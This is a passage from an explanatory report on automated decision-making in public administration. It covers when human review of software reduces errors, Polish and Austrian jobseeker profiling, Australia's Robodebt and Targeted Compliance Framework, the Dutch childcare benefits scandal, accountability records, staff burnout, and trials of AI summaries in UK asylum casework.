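The rate without any review is e, so review reduces errors only if

ed > (1 − e)f

Suppose the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the reviewer corrects 30 percent of its errors but makes 2 percent of its correct results wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the software gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 15 of these but introduces 19 new errors among the 950 correct results, so 54 people receive a wrong decision. The review has raised the error rate from 5 to 5.4 percent.

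In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, only 15 of the 34 overrides were right.

The same reviewer can be a help or a hindrance depending on the software:

| Software's error rate | Error rate after review (d = 30%, f = 2%) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
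| 20% | 15.6% |

The reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the software is wrong in 6.25 percent of cases. As the software improves beyond that point, she may introduce more errors than she corrects unless she also gets better at telling right results from wrong ones. She may well get worse, because a reviewer who finds one error a week is unlikely to read as carefully as one who finds ten a day. An agency would do better to send reviewers the cases in which the software is most often wrong than to have them glance at everything.

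The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. Often they are not, and an agency then has to weigh the harm its reviewers prevent against the harm they cause. If wrongly refusing a housing allowance does three times as much damage as wrongly granting one, a reviewer who prevents 10 wrong refusals and causes 20 wrong payments has done more good than harm, even though two-thirds of her overrides are mistaken.

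The formula also requires a correct answer to count errors against, which is realistic for income or age. For judgements about what is reasonable, the agency must first decide whose answer counts as correct, and experienced officials may disagree.

### Jobseeker profiling in Poland and Austria

Poland and Austria both built software to sort unemployed people by their job prospects, and both left the final decision to a counsellor. Poland used its system nationally, while Austria halted its system before the planned launch.

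*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how Polish job centres used a computer-based interview to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About 2 percent were placed in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

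Counsellors could change the profile but very rarely did. Justified trust is an unlikely explanation, because many offices had a low opinion of the system. In a 2016 government survey of 327 local labour offices, 44.6 percent said that profiling did not allow them to provide better help, according to Gov.pl's *Faster help from the employment office* (2019). AlgorithmWatch adds that 80 percent wanted the system changed. These were the opinions of offices, not of individual counsellors, and a counsellor can think a classification useless without thinking it wrong. Even so, a low override rate where the system is unpopular suggests that caseload, fear of blame or indifference is the reason.

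Counsellors may also have acted on some of their disagreement before the system produced a profile they could override. They conducted the interview and chose among set answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its answers from the unemployed, to stop them manipulating the result. The counsellor therefore had to translate what someone told her into one of the options. If she thought a man needed training, she could choose the answer that fitted her view and accept the profile that followed, and the system would record that she agreed with it.

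In the legal challenge, Poland's Human Rights Commissioner argued that parliament should have set out in a statute which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The Constitutional Tribunal agreed in June 2018 in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*. In May 2019 the president signed an amendment that ended the requirement for labour offices to assign a profile and let them offer anyone any form of help in the act.

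Austria's employment service, the AMS, began work in 2016 on a tool called AMAS. It was designed to estimate a jobseeker's probability of working a certain number of days within a set period, using age, sex, nationality group, education, health, care duties, occupation, career history and the regional labour market. It would then sort people into high, medium and low prospects, with most support going to the middle group. The tool did not include motivation, addiction, debt or housing, so an adviser who asked about them would have known things the score did not reflect.

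The safeguards were good on paper. The AMS's guidelines told advisers to treat the score as a starting point, discuss it with the jobseeker, record any disagreement by the jobseeker, and decide for themselves. The AMS also trained staff not to accept the result without question. But the data-protection authority banned the tool in August 2020, a few months before advisers would have had to start using it. According to the judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the authority reasoned that no sufficiently specific law permitted the processing, that internal guidelines did not guarantee that a person would decide each case, and that advisers with shortened appointments might adopt the score routinely.

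In December 2020 a lower court sided with the AMS, Austria's public employment service, because its guidelines left the decision with advisers. The court treated whether the AMS made sure its staff followed those guidelines as a separate question. Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, set that judgment aside and sent the case back. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the lower court again found for the AMS on 1 September 2025, because advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information.

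By the time the AMS won in court in 2025, it had long since abandoned the tool. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS deleted everything connected with it in autumn 2020, losing nearly all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and that its head said it would not revive the project. Because the national launch never happened, there is no Austrian override rate to compare with Poland's. The regulator's fear that busy advisers would simply adopt the score was reasonable, and Poland's experience makes it more so, but nobody can now test it. The 2025 ruling does not settle the matter either, because it rests on the authority advisers would have had, not on how they would have used it.

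### Reading an override rate

Two benefit offices could each decide 1,000 claims and override the software on 10 of them, a rate of 1 percent. In the first office, the software might have made 10 mistakes and the staff caught them all. In the second, it might have made 200 and the staff corrected only 10. A low override rate can therefore mean that the software is excellent and the staff are attentive, or that the software is poor and the staff approve its results as a formality. A high rate is no more informative, as the bail judges show.

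Telling such offices apart requires knowing how many of the accepted results were wrong. An agency can draw a random sample of decided cases and give the full files to experienced officials who do not know what the software recommended or what their colleague decided. Two officials should assess each file independently, since their disagreements indicate how far the cases have a right answer. The sample has to include both accepted and overridden results.

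Suppose an agency makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions a year using software, and its staff override 2,000 of the results. A sample of these decisions suggests that 4 percent of the accepted results were wrong and 70 percent of the overrides were right. Staff therefore corrected about 1,400 errors, missed 3,920 and created 600. Their review lowered the error rate from 5.3 percent to 4.5 percent, but they missed nearly three-quarters of the software's mistakes.

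The agency would still have to learn why they missed so many. Each cause of deference should leave different traces:

| Cause | What the agency would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Staff decide better when they record their own view before they see the software's |
| Caseload | Overrides become more frequent and more accurate when staff have fewer cases, and many accepted files were never opened |
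| Fear of blame | Staff disagree in anonymous reviews but not in recorded decisions, and their overrides run mostly in the direction that is safer for them |
| Lack of information | Reviewers with the same screen do no better than the original staff, while reviewers with the full file or an interview do |
| Justified trust | Independent reviewers find few errors in the accepted results |

Agencies already hold some of this information. Most case systems can log when an official opened a document and how long she kept it open, although this doesn't prove that she read it. Comparing officials is also useful, but only if they receive similar cases. The bail court's rota ensured this more or less by accident, and a benefits agency could do it deliberately by assigning files at random.

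An agency can also test its reviewers by inserting a few recommendations it knows are wrong. The fault in Allegheny County did this by accident. The agency would have to intercept these cases before any decision took effect. It should also tell staff in advance that such tests exist and keep individual results out of their appraisals, because staff who fear the tests may start overriding correct results as a precaution.

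## Who answers for a wrong automated decision

Even good reviewers miss some of a system's errors, and many systems decide without any reviewer. What happens after a wrong decision takes effect depends on who is accountable for it. Accountability has four parts:

- Explanation: someone can tell the person affected which facts and rules produced the result.
- Correction: someone has the power to change the result and repair the harm.
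- Responsibility: someone has to answer for the error and may face consequences.
- Learning: the agency finds out why the error happened, looks for others it affected, and prevents a repeat.

An official can be in charge of a decision without being able to explain it, correct it or answer for it. Suppose the shopkeeper who closed for the winter receives a refusal signed by the head of the benefits office. The head cannot explain the refusal, because his screen shows only a code. He suspects that it is wrong but cannot reopen a closed file. He is formally responsible, but a contractor wrote the faulty rule before he arrived. If the shopkeeper appeals and wins, the office may correct her file and leave the rule in place for everyone else. Australia's aged-care delegates are in a similar position when they approve funding levels that they are not allowed to change. An accountability gap exists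 when nobody has to explain, correct or answer for a wrong decision.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government ran from 2015 until late 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and built the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. The software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. It divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

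Take a woman who earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, so the software calculates:

26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight

Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. With no earnings she was entitled to the full 550. With 1,000 dollars she would have been entitled to only 550 − (0.5 × 900) = 100. The software concludes that the government overpaid her by 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights:

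13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars

She owes nothing, but averaging overstates her income in the months she claimed benefits. It also understates her income in the months she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so the two errors do not cancel out. Averaging works for someone with a steady wage all year, which people who move in and out of benefits rarely have. Social security law required the government to use what they actually earned in each fortnight.

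### Removing the checks and shifting the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the government also compared tax and benefit records, but an officer investigated a discrepancy before raising a debt and could ask the employer for payslips. The plan for Robodebt projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion. Human Services could not have checked that many cases by hand without hiring many more people, so it had the software contact recipients and left them to find the evidence.

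Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes how the department then sent a letter to the address in its database, which might be out of date. The letter gave no phone number for details and did not say which period the alleged overpayment covered. It directed people to a website, where many clicked "Next" to find out how to contest the claim. By clicking, they admitted the overpayment and agreed to repay it. If someone did not respond after several notices, the department registered the debt, took any tax refund, and passed the rest to private debt collectors.

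It is reasonable to ask recipients about a discrepancy between two databases, since they know when they worked and the government may not. But the scheme treated silence as confirmation, although people might be silent because they had moved, were ill or no longer had their payslips for debts going back to the 2010–11 tax year. In a chapter of *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), the welfare-law scholar Terry Carney contrasts this with a Swedish student-benefit programme that also dealt with varying incomes. Swedish case officers explained the calculation and gave students an immediate chance to correct wrong information.

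Recipients could ask for a review, but they struggled to say what was wrong with a calculation nobody had explained to them. Carney describes debt printouts full of acronyms, and internal reviewers who often looked only for basic errors, such as a mistake about whether someone was part of a couple. Tribunal members had the expertise to understand the calculations, but their rulings corrected only 0.05 percent of the debts.

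Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices and was confident there had been others, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. The scheme ended up costing the government about A$565 million instead of saving money, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

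### What officials did with the legal warnings

In November 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers advised Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, was told in a briefing, as the Royal Commission read it, that the scheme needed a change in the law. But the proposal that a cabinet committee approved the following month did not mention averaging or any legal obstacle.

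The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributes part of this to deception. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told officials at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would be central. Their legal objection then seemed no longer to apply. The Commission also blames an unrealistic timetable, pressure from a superior, and a compliance branch that had a "profound ignorance" of social security law and did not properly involve the department's own lawyers.

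In early 2016, once the scheme was running, compliance officers also warned their managers that something was wrong. That December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups, asked the government to suspend the scheme. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to fix operational problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. Social Services obtained a second legal opinion, which the Royal Commission later found to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The department gave the Ombudsman both opinions and falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed its plans for averaging.

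The Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not challenge the scheme's legality, and the scheme resumed. Holmes blamed the officials who misled the Ombudsman's office, but also the acting Ombudsman himself. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, he had neither sought nor recommended independent legal advice, and his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". In her preface, reprinted in The Mandarin's *Read Catherine Holmes’ robodebt royal commission final report*, Holmes found the privacy regulator, the appeals tribunal and the office that coordinates government legal work equally ineffective at stopping the scheme.

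The tribunal was weak partly because of how departments handled its rulings. Its members decided several cases that questioned whether the debts were lawful, but the tribunal did not routinely publish first-instance rulings, and a win for one recipient did not bind the government in other cases. A department could cancel that recipient's debt and carry on as before. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-instance rulings that raise important legal points and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, so that they could not leave unwelcome advice in draft indefinitely.

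In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, told it that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government then changed course, more than four years after the scheme began. It cancelled the debts and repaid the money it had collected. According to Moynihan, nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero, and a class action ended in a A$1.8 billion settlement.

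### What later proceedings found about individuals

Holmes criticised several ministers and senior officials in her report of July 2023. She found that Morrison, who had since served as prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". In a sealed chapter she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission announced in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. They included two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon.

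The anti-corruption body at first decided to take no action on the referrals. Its own inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a delegate reopened the matter. After 35 days of private hearings, the body published these findings in March 2026:

| Person | Position at the time | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Senior manager, Human Services | Corrupt conduct: misled Social Services in 2015 |
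| Serena Wilson | Senior official, Social Services | Corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister in 2015 | No corrupt conduct |

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) referred nobody for prosecution over Robodebt. Key admissions came from hearings in which witnesses had to answer, and prosecutors cannot use such evidence in a criminal trial. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, argues that the commission made the test for public hearings needlessly strict. The law makes private hearings the rule but leaves some room to decide which cases are exceptional.

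Both findings of corruption concern lies to other officials. The anti-corruption body agreed that the scheme involved serious maladministration, but maladministration is not necessarily corruption. The distinction is justified because people should not be found dishonest for being careless or badly advised. The judge who approved the class-action settlement in 2021 saw little proof that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

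However, if personal responsibility depends on proof of what someone knew, leaders are safer in a department where nobody passes on bad news. In Morrison's case, the anti-corruption body accepted that he had relied on his department, which had certified the proposal as one of 51 in a single budget submission. The committee worked mainly from summaries, in meetings of four to six hours. Ministers could reject the scheme, but they had little time to examine it and did not know the crucial fact about it. Their approval looks much like the formal sign-off of a caseworker with four minutes for each file.

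### Payments the software went on cancelling

The Targeted Compliance Framework is Australia's system for penalising unemployed people who fail to apply for jobs or attend appointments. After repeated failures, a person enters a "penalty zone", where she loses the whole payment for a third failure. She then has to wait four weeks and apply again. An official at Services Australia (formerly Human Services) considers whether she had a reasonable excuse. If the official finds none and records the failure, the software cancels the payment.

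Until April 2022 that was lawful, because the legislation said the government "must" cancel the payment in such a case. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose her income. Nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff. By July 2024 the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Another 45 people lost their payments after the department thought it had stopped cancellations, because it had not yet paused those made under a separate section of the law.

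A human decision-maker considered these people's excuses, perhaps carefully, but neither she nor anyone else made the decision that Parliament had asked for. By law, the computer's decisions counted as those of the head of the employment department, who was therefore responsible for 964 cancellations without having considered any of them.

It is unclear how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if officials had exercised their discretion. Some had probably missed appointments repeatedly and would have lost the money anyway. The decisions were still unlawful, and a mistaken one did serious harm because the benefit was already below the poverty line.

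### Why the quality checks missed it

The employment department, which had drafted the amendment, told the Ombudsman that the change was meant to match existing practice, so it had planned no new procedures. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how much of the process ran automatically, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss it was "critically important". The employment department replied that existing processes would stay the same, and Services Australia had no record of how it had satisfied itself that this was right.

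After that, both agencies ran checks on the assumption that the software was lawful. The employment department tested whether new versions followed its business rules, the instructions programmers work from. They did, but the rules no longer matched the law. Reviews of individual cases looked at whether staff had properly assessed people's conduct and excuses. Services Australia also had a team for cases that had gone badly wrong and a system for finding decisions without a legal basis, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they saw nothing wrong with them.

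More checks of the same kind would not have helped. Someone needed to start with the new section of the act, ask what an official now had to decide, and look for the point in the process where the official decided it. The process had no such point. The same test would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt, whose software also did what its designers intended.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. The employment department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but it did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman accepted that September might have been too early to act, but concluded that the department knew enough to act by March. He found that by continuing the cancellations, it left jobseekers to bear the risk that it was breaking the law.

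This is a failure to learn as much as a failure to correct errors. Holmes published her findings on Robodebt partway through the period of unlawful cancellations, and the same agency had run both systems. Parliament had also ordered the employment department in 2022 to adopt a framework of digital protections covering fairness, transparency and human rights. After the Robodebt report, the department put this off to wait for government-wide rules. More than three years after Parliament's order, it still had no framework.

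Government officials reported in February 2026 that they had carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on legal advice for cabinet proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. But an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claimed in April that nothing had changed on the Commission's proposals for a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better than before but argues that they do little about the structural causes.

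### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters in the 2010s and ordered many to repay years of childcare benefits. An algorithm was only one of several causes, although people often call the case an algorithm scandal. Moynihan mentions the case alongside Robodebt.

From 2013 the authority used a statistical model to score benefit applications for the risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority ruled its use unlawful and discriminatory. Staff did not learn why an application had scored highly. The scores helped determine whom staff examined, but they did not set the size of any debt.

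Other families came under suspicion without it. In one case, investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of around 300 families who used it. Officials decided to treat the parents as a group, without evidence against each of them. They demanded documents, did not always say which ones were missing, and withheld papers from parents who appealed.

The debts were ruinous because officials and judges read the law as requiring full repayment even when parents could not prove they had paid a small part of their share. Suppose a family's childcare costs €11,500, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents owe €1,500. Under this reading, if the parents can prove payment of only €1,200, the tax authority reclaims the entire €10,000. Under a proportional rule, it would reclaim about €260, because €11,200 of the €11,500 was paid. The Council of State,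 the highest court for such disputes, accepted the harsh reading for years, but in October 2019 it decided that the law had allowed a proportional approach.

A rough formula separates the causes:

expected loss = chance of a check × chance that officials find a fault × amount reclaimed

A biased model that doubles one group's chance of a check doubles that group's expected loss, while the all-or-nothing rule in the example multiplies the loss by about 38. Removing the model was necessary but would not have been enough. Families would still have faced ruin under the same rule with a fair model, though a smaller share of them would have been foreign nationals. If the rule had been proportional, the biased model would still have made the checks discriminatory, but most of the debts would have been small.

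As in Australia, there had been a clear warning. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021, and prosecutors decided the same month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government.

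### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over what happened. She compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the reputation of the technology and its makers instead of the driver. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at that altitude suddenly had to. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them so little practice.

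The welfare cases fit this poorly. Phone staff bore much of the public's anger over Robodebt, but no inquiry held them responsible for the scheme. Formal blame went to senior officials and ministers, and in the Netherlands to a whole government. Over the Targeted Compliance Framework, the Ombudsman criticised two agencies but hardly any individuals by name.

One reason is that a plane crash happens at a particular moment, with a known pilot at the controls, whereas Robodebt did its harm through hundreds of thousands of letters sent over several years. The scheme had removed the officer who would have checked each debt, and whom managers could most easily have blamed. If anyone absorbed the impact, it was the recipients, who had to find old payslips and were recorded as agreeing to the debt if they clicked the wrong button. Elish was writing about operators, so applying her idea to recipients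 stretches it, but the mechanism is similar.

Elish's account is a better guide to systems in which an official approves each result, such as ICE's detention tool. A law that requires an official to sign every automated decision, without giving them time or information, puts them in the position she describes. Adding an official can therefore make it easier to assign responsibility, but the assignment may be less fair.

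### Paper files, software logs and the records that matter

Defenders of automation can reply that responsibility was hard to pin down long before computers. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it may be impossible to find one who deserves the blame. Paper records also get lost, as they did in Boston's housing authority, and a caseworker who dislikes a claimant can refuse her and record a reason that looks legitimate.

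Software can make wrong decisions easier to find and correct. Because it applied one method to everyone, a single legal conclusion about averaging settled hundreds of thousands of cases, and the government could find the people it owed money. It could also count exactly how many jobseekers had their payments cancelled. If 500 caseworkers had each misread the law in their own way, finding all the victims would have required rereading every file.

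But a log usually records what the software did, and the hardest questions in these cases concerned what people knew and decided. A perfect log of Robodebt would have shown averaging in every case. It would not have shown who received the legal advice of 2014 or why the cabinet proposal left it out. Nor would it have helped the recipient, who could not see it. Logged software is easier to audit than a paper office only if the agency keeps certain other records too:

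| Record | What it would have shown in these cases |
|---|---|
| The section of law behind each software rule, and who approved that reading | Which rule to change when "must" became "may" |
| The source of each figure, and whether it is a measurement or an estimate | That Robodebt's fortnightly incomes were averages |
| What the official saw, and which outcomes she could choose | That staff who assessed jobseekers' excuses never decided whether to cancel |
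| Each legal warning, who received it and how they responded | Who knew of the 2014 advice, or of Palmen's memo |
| Appeals and complaints, grouped by the rule in dispute | That different people were challenging debts for the same reason |

The first of these is probably the cheapest. An agency that links each rule to a section of law can search for every rule affected by an amendment, the way a programmer searches for every use of a variable. Someone still has to read the results and understand the law, but no longer has to remember which rules exist.

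Recording legal warnings is harder, because officials who expect a written opinion to raise problems may avoid asking for one. Requiring an opinion would help. The anti-corruption body suggested that independent lawyers confirm in writing that such a budget measure is lawful before cabinet considers it, and that ministers receive the full opinion with the proposal.

Someone outside the agency must also be able to read the records. The Royal Commission recommended making business rules public, which would have let a welfare lawyer find the averaging rule in 2015. The lawyer would not have needed to see anyone's personal file, because the error was in the rule and not in anyone's data. Auditors with access to individual files can check whether the software followed the published rules and whether officials ever used the discretion the law gave them.

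## Burnout and workarounds among staff

The people who work with a faulty system often see what is wrong long before an auditor does. Robodebt's compliance officers warned their managers in early 2016, more than three years before the government gave up the scheme. Staff who cannot get a system fixed may wear themselves out, resign, or find unofficial ways to reach the result they think is right. There is much better evidence about their workarounds than about their burnout.

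### How automation could wear staff out

Burnout has a narrower meaning in research than in conversation. In the best-known questionnaire, which the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981, people report how often they feel emotionally drained by their work, treat clients as objects, and feel they achieve something worthwhile. The World Health Organization similarly describes burnout as exhaustion, cynicism about the job and reduced effectiveness, all resulting from chronic stress at work.

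Burnout is different from stress, dissatisfaction and loss of skill. A caseworker who has a terrible week before a deadline may recover by Monday. One who thinks the new software is useless may still go home full of energy, and one who can no longer work out a benefit by hand may be content. Resignations are also a poor measure of burnout, because people leave for better pay too.

Automation could cause burnout by changing the mix of cases. Suppose a caseworker spends 30 hours a week on 24 simple claims, which take half an hour each, and six difficult ones, which take three hours each. Software takes over the simple claims, and her manager fills the 12 free hours with four additional difficult ones. She still works 30 hours, but she now has ten difficult claims instead of six, with no easy ones in between.

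Clerks may have to correct mistakes made by automation software. *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making*, a master's thesis by Huynh (2025), reviews Swedish research on software that performs clerks' routine computer tasks. In that research, agencies did not consider early enough who would monitor the software, so the job came as a surprise to staff, who sometimes lacked the skills for it and did not want it.

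Other staff have to face people the software has refused, and cannot explain or change the result. The sociologist Robert Karasek argued in 1979 that work causes the most strain when it combines heavy demands with little control. An official who signs decisions she cannot alter faces both, and she also expects to be blamed if one is wrong.

The same software could improve the caseworker's job if her manager left her some of the 12 hours. She would lose the dullest part of her work and have more time for people with complicated lives. Whether automation exhausts staff probably depends at least as much on targets and staffing as on the software.

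### Surveys, Indiana and Robodebt

To show that automation causes burnout, researchers would have to survey the same staff before and after their agency introduced the software, and compare them with similar staff elsewhere who did not yet have it. No such study seems to exist for public employees whose agencies automated decisions about people. The available evidence consists of surveys that cannot isolate the effect of software, a few case histories, and testimony.

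A July 2025 survey of British asylum caseworkers shows that an office can cause its staff great distress even with little automation. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found that 69.8 percent wanted to leave at once or within a year, citing low morale, anxiety, exhaustion and sickness. The figures come from therandomarchivist's *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, a blog post that argues for a stricter asylum system. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42.2 percent, typically after about 11 months in the job.

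The Home Office did not give all its caseworkers AI summaries of asylum interviews until April 2026, so the summaries cannot explain these figures. Hurried recruitment, weak training and rising targets are more likely causes. If a 2027 survey finds caseworkers equally exhausted, blaming the software without comparing the results with those of 2025 would be a mistake.

Shorey (2025) makes a more direct case against automation in *AI and Government Workers*, a report from the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank. She argues that AI can make public jobs more stressful, devalue workers' skills and leave individuals with more responsibility. She draws on news reports, academic articles, public documents and private meetings rather than a new survey of staff. She cites a survey in which more than 75 percent of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way, but it comes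 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and was not specific to public administration.

Shorey also describes a cycle of understaffing. Employees who cover for missing colleagues burn out and resign, which creates more vacancies that agencies struggle to fill. One analysis found that the number of applicants for government jobs halved between 2021 and 2022. Managers then look to technology, as Idaho's head of human resources did when she sought ways to enrol people in benefits with fewer staff. If understaffing causes both burnout and automation, simple comparisons between offices with and without new software are misleading, because burnout will be more common in the automated offices even if the software does no harm.

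Critics of automation cite Indiana's welfare modernisation more often than any other case. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM to change how people applied for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and food stamps. Most of the state's caseworkers moved to private employers. Applicants, who had previously met a caseworker in person, now entered their details online or phoned a call centre, scheduled an interview and faxed in their documents. Staff worked through a queue of tasks, and nobody followed a case from beginning to end.

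Many applications went wrong. Shorey, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, writes that new call-centre employees were too inexperienced for complex calls and could not keep up with indexing millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50 percent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many of them burned out and left. The state cancelled the contract in 2009.

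The rise in denials is well established, but the claim about burnout rests on what people told Eubanks, and nobody appears to have measured it. Indiana also outsourced, centralised and automated the work at the same time. Untrained call-centre staff and lost faxes would have exhausted the workers who had to correct the resulting errors even if people had made every decision. The case is better evidence against breaking up casework and handing it to contractors than against software that decides claims.

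The evidence on how Robodebt affected staff is limited to testimony. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that she had warned her superiors, and in 2017 the head of her department, that the scheme was producing debts people did not owe. She knew the method was wrong but could not stop it. After hearing from such staff, the Commission recommended creating a better system for staff feedback and having senior executives spend time in frontline jobs.

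Such testimony can establish what managers were told and how they responded, but not how many employees burned out, because witnesses are not a random sample. The government was also limiting staff numbers and outsourcing part of its phone service in those years, which may have contributed to burnout. Still, an employee who has to collect a debt she believes is false has a reason for distress that more staff would not remove.

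### Staff who like the software

Many officials are glad to hand over routine work. Huynh interviewed welfare staff in Estonia and Denmark and found that views of automation differed clearly between those who pay benefits and those who provide social services. Benefits staff mostly approved of it because it was faster, reduced mistakes and applied the same rules to everyone. They were open to more automation where the data were good and clients could use the online systems, as long as a person oversaw it.

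Social-services staff were much more sceptical. Their work involves judging how someone is coping, often from tone of voice or behaviour, and they feared that software would miss these signs and reduce their contact with clients. One manager responsible for both kinds of work said that income and residence were easier to automate than needs that require individual assessment. Huynh interviewed only a few people from each group and asked about their values and opinions rather than burnout, but the pattern matches the Dutch experience that if/then rules are the easiest to convert into code.

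Staff can also like one use of a tool and resent another. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of an American child-welfare agency, reports that 14 of 20 participants valued a sex-trafficking detection tool as a training aid because it kept caseworkers alert to warning signs. Supervisors went through it with their staff when a worrying case came up. The same people disliked the mandatory reporting that came with it.

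### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The best evidence that software can reduce officials' workload comes from Britain, though it is not very strong. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools between May and December 2024. One uses a large language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises policy information about the applicant's country.

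Caseworkers who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster than a comparison group, which implies a review time of about 72 minutes without the tool. The policy search saved 37 minutes per case. A check of sampled decisions found similar quality with and without each tool. No interviewee thought the summaries had influenced a decision.

The results on errors and confidence were more mixed. Specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. Even after that, 23 percent of users were not fully confident in what they read. Only 42 percent thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, and some users complained that they could not see where in the transcript a statement came from. Still, 65 percent wanted to keep using the tool.

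Only 26 users answered the survey, of whom about 17 wanted to continue and 6 had doubts. Participants logged their own times, and the department chose the offices because they were available. The evaluation did not measure burnout. The main problem is that caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that a specialist had already approved, and having a specialist approve the summaries for every case would be far too expensive.

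Specialists have checked very few summaries since the national launch. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, says they checked 0.3 percent of those produced between April and July. The report is based on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22 percent) failed. The department has not published its marking form, so a failure could be anything from a missing date to an invented fact, and the 22 percent rate may not be comparable with the pilot's 9 percent.

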